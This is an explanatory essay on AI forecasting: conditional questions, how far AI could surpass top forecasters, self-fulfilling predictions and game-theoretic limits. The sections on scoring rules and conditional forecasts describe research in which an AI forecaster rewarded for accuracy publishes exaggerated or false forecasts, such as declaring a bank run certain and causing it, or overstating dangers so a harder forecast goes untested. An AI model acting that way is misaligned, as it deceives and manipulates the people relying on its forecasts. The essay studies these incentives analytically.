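Most tournament questions ask what will happen, not what would follow from a choice. After talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, Astral Codex Ten reported that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition meant. The staff expected gradual improvement but would not guess whether current systems were better or worse than an average intelligent person. They still thought superforecasters were ahead, and were preparing a new test.

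Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking the model Claude Opus 5 about a law to pause the training of advanced AI. The model put the chance of an AI disaster causing over a billion dollars of damage at 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would pass it only after some great shock, which would also make the damage likely. The forecast was a sensible estimate of the danger in a world where the law had passed, but it provided almost no information about the law's effects. A legislator could misread it as evidence that the law would cause disasters.

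One remedy is for the forecaster to add to the condition whether the shock has happened, then compare outcomes with and without the law in each case. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but there is no known study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

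FutureSearch instead tells the model to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The company uses this method only when one identified person will decide soon, supplies the relevant facts and cannot easily reverse the choice. A user who asks for advice on their own decision often meets these conditions, but a legislator asking what Congress will do does not. So far, FutureSearch has judged the method by reading the models' reasoning, which cannot show whether the predicted effects are right.

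Researchers can use the game Freeciv to test whether models can forecast the effects of a change, because they can load the same saved game twice and alter one thing. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic in one experiment and gave it 500 gold in another. In both experiments, all nine models forecast the altered games more accurately when told about the change. The average gain was small, between 0.013 and 0.062.

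A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Adding a meaningless condition left its Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.165 against 0.169. Adding the real switch to a republic worsened the score to 0.360, well above the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the content of the condition, not just the word "if". That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model's strong response was correct. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, and warn that skill against Freeciv's rule-based players may not carry over to human-like opponents who adapt.

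### Underestimating AI progress

Forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Problems that year.

Some experts doubt that this reveals a special weakness. Even for a calibrated forecaster, one in twenty of the events given a 5% chance should happen, and the outcomes of questions about AI progress tend to be correlated. The odds against five unrelated events all happening, each with a 5% chance, are about three million to one. If all five depended on a single faster-than-expected advance, the odds against would be only 19 to 1. On this view, forecasters made one large mistake about the years from 2022 to 2026, which affected their forecasts on many questions.

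Others suspect that forecasters underestimated AI progress because of their method. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly for present circumstances. This works when the future resembles the past, but people who reasoned from a general theory, such as the idea that larger models trained on more data keep improving, may have forecast AI progress better. In Tetlock's study, experts with one big theory usually did worse, so an advisor would need to recognise in advance which fields are the exceptions. The record so far is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because either would produce the same run of underestimates.

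The error could also affect advice on other subjects, since AI may change the economy or the balance of military power during the forecast period. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress does not solve the problem. The forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply for each one.

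## How much better than the best forecasters a perfect one could be

The best AI systems now forecast events over the next few months about as well as the best people. How much further they could improve depends on how much of the remaining error is impossible to remove. A perfect forecaster here means one that gives every event the probability that the best obtainable information supports. Some writers think top human forecasters are already close to that standard, and others think they fall well short. Nobody has measured the gap directly, so both sides argue from comparisons.

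### Small gains over simple models

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, asked how much prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, improve on much cruder methods. They chose sports and films because those markets were large and had thousands of results to check. For American football, the crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance of winning every game. A second model added the teams' recent records:

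P(home team wins) = 0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2

R_A is the share of the home team's last 16 games that it won, and R_B is the same for the visitors. The researchers then compared the methods' predictions of the final margin by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual margins.

| Method | Error in the predicted margin (points) |
|---|---|
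| Home advantage only | 14.5 |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 |
| Average guess in an online prediction contest | 13.4 |
| Betting markets | 13.3 |

The Las Vegas betting market was only 3% more accurate than a model that ignored injuries, weather and everything else about the game. Over 19,633 baseball games, the market and the equivalent model had the same error to two decimal places. For the opening weekends of 97 films, a model that used the numbers of screens and web searches came within 6% of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, when error was measured on a logarithmic scale. In dollars, the market was typically off by a factor of 1.92 and the model by a factor of 1.99.

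Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction". They anticipated the objection that football leagues keep their teams evenly matched, which leaves little to predict. When they looked only at games between a winning team and a losing one, the gap stayed small, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points for the markets and 13.5 for the model. To check whether the Las Vegas market's prediction left out anything obvious, they added the identities of the two teams to it, but the error did not fall.

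The weak step in the argument is inferring a limit on all methods from a small gap between two. The market and the model may both have missed the same things, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge may have.

Reeves still defends a low ceiling. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at them. He writes that even a superintelligence could do little better than a simple rule at predicting a game between two top teams. But he adds in a footnote that "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence and limits his claim to the next couple of years, so we can learn little from it about a perfect forecaster. He also denies that a ceiling on forecasting would make AI less powerful in general. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a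 children's board game that involves no skill, so a machine's failure to beat people at it would reveal nothing about the machine's intelligence.

### A prediction about geopolitics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the low-ceiling view to world events in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most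 tasks are not like chess. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), from the policy institute RAND, offers a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how large the irreducible error in geopolitics is, so their claim rests mainly on a general view of human abilities. The claim can still be tested, and the 2026 results have not refuted it, since AI systems have roughly matched the best people without clearly passing them. But an AI on its way to a much higher level would also match them at some point. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the prediction "a great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

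Deciding who was right may still be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. About half of the Good Judgment Project's improvement came from reducing noise, so an AI might beat human teams mainly by being more consistent. People would disagree about whether that was a meaningful victory.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, argues that the right contest has not taken place. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that Metaculus's professionals are not the company's own Superforecasters, whose method depends on pooling a diverse group, and that the leading AI companies have not accepted its invitation to compete. The objection matters because the prediction was mainly about teams, although Metaculus did pool its professionals'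 forecasts. ForecastBench does include superforecasters, but according to *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scoring, only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and these count for as much in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

AI forecasters could stall at the human level even if much better forecasts are possible, because a system that mostly repeats market prices will stop improving at the market's level. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. It also describes a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and, in explaining one forecast, acknowledged relying heavily on the market. A stall would therefore not prove Narayanan and Kapoor right, although they will have been wrong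 if AI forecasters climb well past the best human teams.

Profits from betting are also weaker evidence than they look. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Unless he was extremely lucky, many of Kalshi's prices must have been wrong, but the best human forecasters can beat market prices too. Alexander thinks the bots' main advantage is that they can check and bet on hundreds of markets a week. The developer told Alexander he could not do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money.

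### Three analogies for the room that is left

Alexander's reply to Reeves, the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, begins by noting that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain, because nobody would watch "heightball", an imaginary sport in which the tallest player wins. He also compares the 3% with the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. Adding the teams' records to the football model cut its error by 0.8 points, and moving from that model to the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much. (The post calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

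That answer is fair for football but not for films, where the numbers of screens and searches cut the error on the logarithmic scale from 1.90 to 0.69 and the market cut it only to 0.65. The market's further reduction was about 3% of the reduction from screens and searches.

On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the professionals beat a flat 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat it by only 0.04. Alexander takes this as a sign that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. It probably is, on average, but easy questions account for some of the difference. One of his examples is whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. Anyone who answers 1% to such a question can expect to beat a flat 50% by 0.24. If half of the questions were that easy, they alone would produce an average gain of 0.12, even if nobody had any skill on the rest. The 0.13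 also measures how much the professionals improved on a flat 50%, not how much room for improvement remains. Their score was about 0.12, so even someone who knew every outcome in advance could improve on it by no more than that.

To estimate how much forecasting could still improve, Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which an average person gets about 0, a professional forecaster 35 and a perfect record 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then supposes that a market dominated by very good forecasters prices an event at 50% and that the event happens. The last column shows the probability that the best possible AI would have given the event, on average.

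| Analogy | Best possible AI's score | Average probability for events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| AI improves on Samotsvety as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The best forecasters are as far from perfect as the best chess players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander bases his chess estimate on handicaps. When machines first beat the human champion, a handicap of one pawn restored the human lead. Machines can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three because the figure may still be rising. Three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. To apply this to forecasting, he takes the difference between the scores of Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals, triples it, and adds the result to the best human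 score.

This makes the result very sensitive to Samotsvety's score. If the team scores 40, it leads the professionals by 5 points and the ceiling is 40 + 15 = 55, slightly below the estimate from the first analogy. If it scores 50, it leads by 15 and the ceiling is 50 + 45 = 95, which is close to knowing the future. The second analogy has the same problem, since its estimate of 65 assumes that Samotsvety scores 50 and would fall to 45 if the team scored 40.

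Chess is also a poor guide to irreducible uncertainty because both players can see the whole board and perfect play depends only on calculation. Some readers of Alexander's draft objected that AI can practise chess against itself millions of times. He replied that he was using chess to judge how close people come to the best possible performance, not how easily an AI could reach it. But even if people were equally bad at calculation in chess and forecasting, they could be much closer to the limit in forecasting, because some of the facts that decide the outcome do not exist yet.

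Alexander says that nobody can calculate the limit convincingly, that some of his inputs are guesses and that he relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps on it don't represent equal progress. He describes Samotsvety's published record as something of an advertisement. He accepts that the true figure could be completely different if AI turns out much better or worse than earlier advances in forecasting.

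He also treats geopolitical questions as a single category, although he suspects they vary widely. He suggests that someone who fully understood both AI and economics could say with near certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, because the answer also depends on laws and governments that don't exist yet. Still, better reasoning would probably improve forecasts on that question more than forecasts of a football match.

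The abilities and faults of present systems give a more direct reason to expect some room for improvement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes how Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Few human forecasters would go to that trouble. The same bots sometimes cannot open web pages that people can read, and sometimes misapply basic probability. Fixing such faults should improve their forecasts, though nobody knows by how much.

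### What an average of 54% or 62% would mean

An improvement from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but the average conceals much larger differences on single questions. Suppose that a market gives many events a 50% chance and that half of them happen. A better forecaster, who is also calibrated, gives half of these events a probability of 0.5 + d and the other half 0.5 − d. Among the events that happen, a share 0.5 + d had received the higher forecast and a share 0.5 − d the lower one. The average forecast for events that happen is therefore

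(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d²

Setting this equal to 0.54 gives a d of about 0.14, so the forecaster would say 64% or 36% when the market is at 50%. The next table shows the same calculation for Alexander's other figures, along with the expected gain from staking 1 at even money on the side the forecaster favours.

| Average for events that happen | Forecasts where the market says 50% | Expected Brier score (market: 0.25) | Expected gain per bet |
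|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 62% | 26% or 74% | 0.19 | 0.49 |

Even the smallest estimated improvement would therefore be worth a lot to someone who could bet against the market, and more if they could reinvest their winnings. But most of the uncertainty would remain. Even in the most generous case, the best possible AI's expected Brier score on these questions would still be about three quarters of the market's, and it would favor the wrong outcome about a quarter of the time.

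The same averages could also come from a forecaster who agrees with the market on most questions and knows the answer to a few. Knowing the outcome of 8% of them and giving 50% on the rest produces an average of 54%, and knowing 24% produces 62%. The Brier scores would match those in the table. But with one unit staked on each question, the expected gain at 54% would be only 0.08 per question, because the forecaster would have no advantage on the other 92%. The difference would matter a great deal to a foreign ministry that wants to know whether its neighbour will invade. The first kind of forecaster would give it a modest shift in the odds, while the second would probably tell it nothing new but would have a small chance of knowing the answer.

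Alexander's figures cover only questions that someone has already asked. He expects a better forecaster to also notice dangers nobody has written a question about, such as a new pandemic, and scores on existing questions would not measure that ability.

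## Predictions that change what they predict

A tournament forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 30% chance doesn't change the odds of one, because neither army reads the forecast. People might pay much more attention to a famous advisor. If investors believed the advisor's forecast of a recession, they might cut their spending and cause it.

In a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", the sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can cause itself to come true. In his best-known example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, so the bank fails. A self-defeating prediction makes itself less likely to come true. If a radio station forecasts a jam on a bridge, enough drivers may choose another route to keep the bridge clear.

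In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) traces the difference to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, as in traffic. Voters may include both kinds. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the party that leads the polls, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards one that trails. Researchers disagree about how strong these effects are.

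Reflexivity also makes forecasts harder to check, because people can make a baseless rumour come true, or a sound forecast fail, by believing it and acting on it.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the published forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. He illustrated the problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover to escape Professor Moriarty. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets off early at Canterbury. But if Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have gone to Canterbury, and if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover. Whenever one man predicts the other correctly, the other has a reason to change his plan. Game theorists later proposed that both men should choose at random.

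Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections the same year, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Let P be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(P) the share the candidate wins once voters have reacted. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P. On a graph, this happens wherever the curve R meets the diagonal line on which the result equals the forecast. A vote share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

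Suppose the candidate would win 60% if nobody published a forecast. Some voters sympathise with the underdog, so every point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate a quarter of a point:

R(P) = 60 − 0.25(P − 50)

Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will win 60% of the vote, but publishing the forecast affects how people vote and the candidate wins only 57.5%. If R(P) is the candidate's share of the vote after the pollster publishes a forecast of P, setting R(P) equal to P gives 58%, so a published forecast of 58% would come true.

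Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists, and concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of predicting privately. But finding that forecast can be much harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole public reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. Whether a correct forecast exists also depends on the model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

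### When the reaction jumps

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven doubted that voters always react smoothly to forecasts. He noted that some people want a candidate to have support but not to win, and may desert as soon as a forecast puts the candidate above 50%.

Suppose the candidate would win 55% of the vote if the forecast were 50% or less, but only 45% if it were higher. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 5 points. But if a forecast above 50% lost the candidate only 3 points instead of 10, a forecast of 52% would come true.

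Randomness can make a correct forecast possible again if it smooths out the jump in people's response. If some voters desert when the forecast reaches 48%, others at 50% and others at 53%, the result falls gradually from 55% to 45% as the forecast rises, and at some point the two are equal. The same applies to one person whose chance of doing something falls gradually as the forecast rises.

Even when the outcome is partly random, there may be no correct forecast if the event's probability jumps as the forecast changes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above 50%, so no single forecast is right. But if a forecaster chooses at random between 50% and a number slightly above it, the event will happen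 as often as the forecasts imply on average. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn randomised forecasts of this kind from experience, however abruptly people react. After n observations, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

This guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way. Someone who separated forecasts of exactly 50% from those slightly above would find that the event happened 51% of the time when the forecast was exactly 50% and 49% of the time when it was slightly higher. In the election example, the same separation would produce results of 55% and 45%, each about five points from the forecast. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In Perdomo's example, the randomised forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.25. Announcing 0% every time would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for a better score of 0.01.

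### Retraining until the forecasts settle

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied the same problem in machine learning. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new repayment records, which the old model influenced.

Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a case Z. The researchers distinguish two kinds of model:

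stable: θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the smallest error when each candidate is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

The two can differ, as a version of the researchers' coin-tossing example shows. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants are strong and half weak, and that if everyone were charged the same interest rate, 70% of the strong and 30% of the weak would repay. The bank instead offers better terms to people it expects to repay. Each percentage point its forecast is above 50% raises the chance of repayment by 0.2 points, and each point below lowers it by the same amount. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, which match the proportions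 that repay. The forecasts with the best Brier score are about 83% and 17%, although 77% and 23% repay. These forecasts exaggerate the difference between the groups, but they also make the borrowers easier to predict, which improves the score from 0.188 to 0.183.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The slope of the loss function changes no faster than β as the data or settings change, and its curvature is at least γ. A one-unit change in the settings therefore shifts the data enough to move the best model by at most εβ/γ. If this bound is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before, but if it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle.

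For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so people's reaction must be smaller than the change in the forecast that caused it. The pollster's voters meet this condition because their support shifts by only a quarter of a point for each point the forecast changes. If the pollster keeps publishing the result that the last forecast would have produced, the forecasts run 60%, 57.5%, 58.1%, 58.0%. If voters reacted six times as strongly, a forecast of 54% would come true, but the pollster's forecasts would run 60%, 45%, 67.5%, 33.75%, moving further from 54% each time. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), one remedy is to slow the retraining to prevent large jumps in the model.

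*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can also settle on a very poor forecast. Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives an event the probability 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). The probability changes by less than the forecast does, so retraining settles at 50%, where the two match. Yet 50% has the worst expected Brier score of any forecast, 0.25 (lower is better). Announcing 100% would make the event 90% likely and score 0.10.

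### Why rewards for accuracy can produce dishonest forecasts

Developers might train an advisor by rewarding it for accuracy. The Brier score encourages honesty as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. If a forecast of q changes the event's probability to f(q), the expected score is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

The forecaster now influences both terms. A forecast is self-consistent if f(q) = q, which makes the first term zero. Moving a small distance h from such a forecast raises the first term in proportion to h² but can lower the second in proportion to h. A slight exaggeration therefore usually lowers the total, unless the probability is 50% or does not respond to the forecast.

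*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to all strictly proper scoring rules, meaning those that make honesty the uniquely best policy when forecasts have no effect. For each of these rules, the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent in some cases. If the rule is smooth, then under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme.

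In their main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast q is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

so the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The next table applies the Brier score to these and two other forecasts.

| Published forecast of a run | Probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
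|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A 100% forecast of a bank run scores better than any other forecast. An AI that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a run was certain and probably cause one, although it could have published an honest forecast of 10%. The score does not include the harm from the bank's collapse.

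For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency, if there is a known limit on how strongly the world reacts. But these rules must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

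The researchers also simulated 948 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. Under a version of the Brier score, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. That distance covers all five probabilities together, so it doesn't mean each was off by 10 percentage points. The researchers describe the simulation as a toy model, so it can't establish how large such errors would be in practice.

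Another approach is to train the forecaster to match the world's reaction to its previous forecast, without rewarding it for changing that reaction. This is again a form of retraining, and the final forecast depends on the first one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads step by step to 10%, while one of 70% leads to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer, because the AI is not choosing between the two outcomes to serve a goal. Earlier work on AI oracles mostly tried to avoid the problem by having the oracle make predictions about worlds it could not influence.

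### Does logic limit prediction?

Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people come to know, and anyone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it. This shows that no reasoner can foresee the full content of its own future discoveries. But an advisor that already knows how to build a better battery might predict that a rival will soon work it out too. It could also give a 60% chance of a cure for some disease by 2040 without knowing what the cure will be.

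Scriven's main argument concerns a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. He assumes that this person has all the predictor's information and can work out what it implies before choosing. If the information implied that the person would turn left, the person would turn right. The reverse holds for a right turn, so the information cannot lead to a correct prediction. Keeping the prediction secret makes no difference, because the person can reproduce it.

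David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both the predictor and the person could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will calculate, including the person's reconstruction of the predictor's reasoning. The more one of them calculates, the more the other may have to, so perhaps no amount of time is enough for both. If the predictor is much faster, it may finish while the person cannot. Scriven's conclusion therefore holds only if his assumptions can be true together, which he had not shown.

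Scriven allowed that a predictor could succeed by using data the person did not know about or a skill the person could not reproduce. A superhuman advisor would usually have both advantages against a rival with no advisor. Scriven's argument matters more when the rival has an equally good advisor and access to the same facts.

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proved limits that do not depend on the laws of physics and would hold even without chaos or quantum uncertainty. One of them, which appears in his later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), concerns two devices that answer yes-or-no questions. If users can set up each device in any way, however the other is set up, at least one device cannot infallibly predict the other.

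To see why, suppose each device could correctly predict the other's answer. The first is asked "Will the second device answer yes?" and the second is asked "Will the first device answer no?" If the first answers yes, the second must also answer yes, but that means the first must answer no. If the first answers no, the second must also answer no, which means the first must answer yes. Both cases are contradictory.

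Wolpert's theorem shows that two devices cannot both predict each other perfectly. It still allows one to predict the other perfectly, or both to be right nearly all the time. A user with the only superhuman advisor could therefore have a large edge, but two users with equally good advisors could not both be certain what the other's advisor would say.

### Private advice and visible actions

Keeping a forecast secret prevents people from reacting to its announcement. But people usually want forecasts in order to act on them, and others may react to those actions. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent reviews a driver's terrible record and refuses to insure him. The agent never announces a prediction, but the driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and proves the agent wrong.

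An importer who learns from an advisor that the harvest will fail could face a similar problem. The importer could buy a few tonnes of grain without attracting attention, but buying a million tonnes would push up the price, and other traders might guess the reason, leaving less profit for the importer. Private forecasts are therefore most useful when the user can act on a small scale or finish acting before anyone responds.

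Scriven also concluded that in a conflict, if acting on a secret insight would alert the opponent, its holder should wait until there is a great deal to gain. Someone using an advisor's forecasts might therefore have to pass up smaller opportunities, so an accurate forecast could give them a much smaller advantage than its accuracy suggests.

Conditional forecasts remove some of the circularity. If a ministry asks whether it will impose sanctions, its reaction to the answer could make the answer false. If it instead asks what would happen after sanctions, the advisor still has to predict how other countries would respond, but not how its own answer will affect the ministry's choice.

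Another problem with rewarding conditional forecasts for accuracy is that experts may do better by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues trace this problem to research on decision markets, where experts forecast the results of different options before someone chooses one. Suppose the effects of sanctions are hard to predict, while the results of doing nothing are predictable. An advisor could exaggerate the dangers of sanctions so that the ministry does nothing. The advisor would then get a good score on the easier forecast, and the false one would never be tested. One proposed remedy is for the decision maker to sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested. For sanctions or a war, a random choice could do more harm than the dishonesty it prevents.

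### Power over which forecast comes true

Reflexivity can also give an advisor's user more power. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest, and each would be calibrated over many similar cases. Whoever chooses between them largely decides whether the bank survives, and a later check of the forecaster's accuracy would not reveal that anyone had chosen.

This power depends on people's reactions pushing the outcome in the same direction as the forecast, and strongly enough for the curve R to meet the diagonal more than once. If a higher forecast always makes the event less likely, as with the traffic jam, R slopes downwards and can meet the diagonal only once, so there are never two self-consistent forecasts to choose between.

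In Palacio-Vera's model, if nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. For example, a trusted advisor could announce which of two equally good messaging apps most people will use, and people would join that one because they expected others to. The announcement would come true without superhuman foresight, and a well-known human forecaster might do just as well.

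A forecaster who knows exactly how much people will believe an announcement could also publish a false forecast while privately predicting the true result. In the bank example, announcing a 1% chance of a run would lower the actual chance to about 8%, compared with 10% after an honest forecast. The gain is small, and it would disappear if depositors discovered the lie and stopped believing the forecasts. Choosing the honest 10% forecast over the honest 90% one lowers the chance of a run far more, without that risk. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that users might consult an AI forecaster only when exactly one forecast is self-consistent and its outcome is desirable. Users would then need to know how people would react to a forecast before asking for one.

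## Opponents who randomize or adapt

An opponent often wants a forecast to fail, whereas depositors and voters who react to one rarely care whether it comes true. A smuggler who guesses which road the customs officers will watch takes another one. If he fears that the officers' advisor has predicted this too, he can toss a coin to choose his road, as game theorists recommended for Holmes and Moriarty. For the simplest kind of conflict, game theory gives the exact payoff that an opponent who randomizes can secure against any reasoner, however intelligent.

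### A guard and two sites

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two sites, worth 3 and 1, and a defender can guard only one. An attack destroys an unguarded site but does no damage to a guarded one. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the defender's loss.

| | Defender guards the richer site | Defender guards the poorer site |
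|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes the richer site | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes the poorer site | 1 | 0 |

Any fixed choice is a mistake against an opponent who can predict it. Either side can instead use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let x be the probability that the attacker strikes the richer site, and y the probability that the defender guards it. The expected loss is

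L = 3x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y

If the attacker sets x at 1/4, this becomes (3/4)(1 − y) + (3/4)y, which is 3/4 whatever y is, so the defender expects to lose 3/4 however it chooses which site to guard. If the defender sets y at 3/4, the expected loss is again 3/4 whatever the attacker does. This is the game's minimax value, the expected payoff each side can guarantee however clever the other is. The attacker mostly strikes the poorer site because the richer one usually has a guard.

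John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has such a value. If the matrix A lists the first player's payoffs, and p and q are the two players' mixed strategies, then

max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq

On the left, the first player commits to a mix and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. Because the two sides are equal, a player who has the right mix loses nothing by revealing it. Even if the attacker published the figure of 1/4, an advisor that knew it and had studied the attacker for years could not push the defender's expected loss below 3/4. Foreseeing the actual choice would cut the loss to 0, because the defender would guard the right site every time.

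### What better reasoning can still gain

The minimax value can favor one player. The defender in this example can only lose, and an advisor that finds the ideal mix just limits the losses. A richer or better armed player may have a large guaranteed advantage without predicting anything.

Von Neumann's theorem also assumes a fixed list of options, and an advisor might add to it. For two sites worth a and b, the minimax loss is ab/(a + b), which is 3/4 if the sites are worth 1 and 3. If engineers reinforced the more valuable site so that a successful attack there caused a loss of 1 instead of 3, the minimax loss would fall to 1/2. If they found a way for the same troops to protect both sites, it would fall to 0. Neither improvement requires knowing what the attacker will do.

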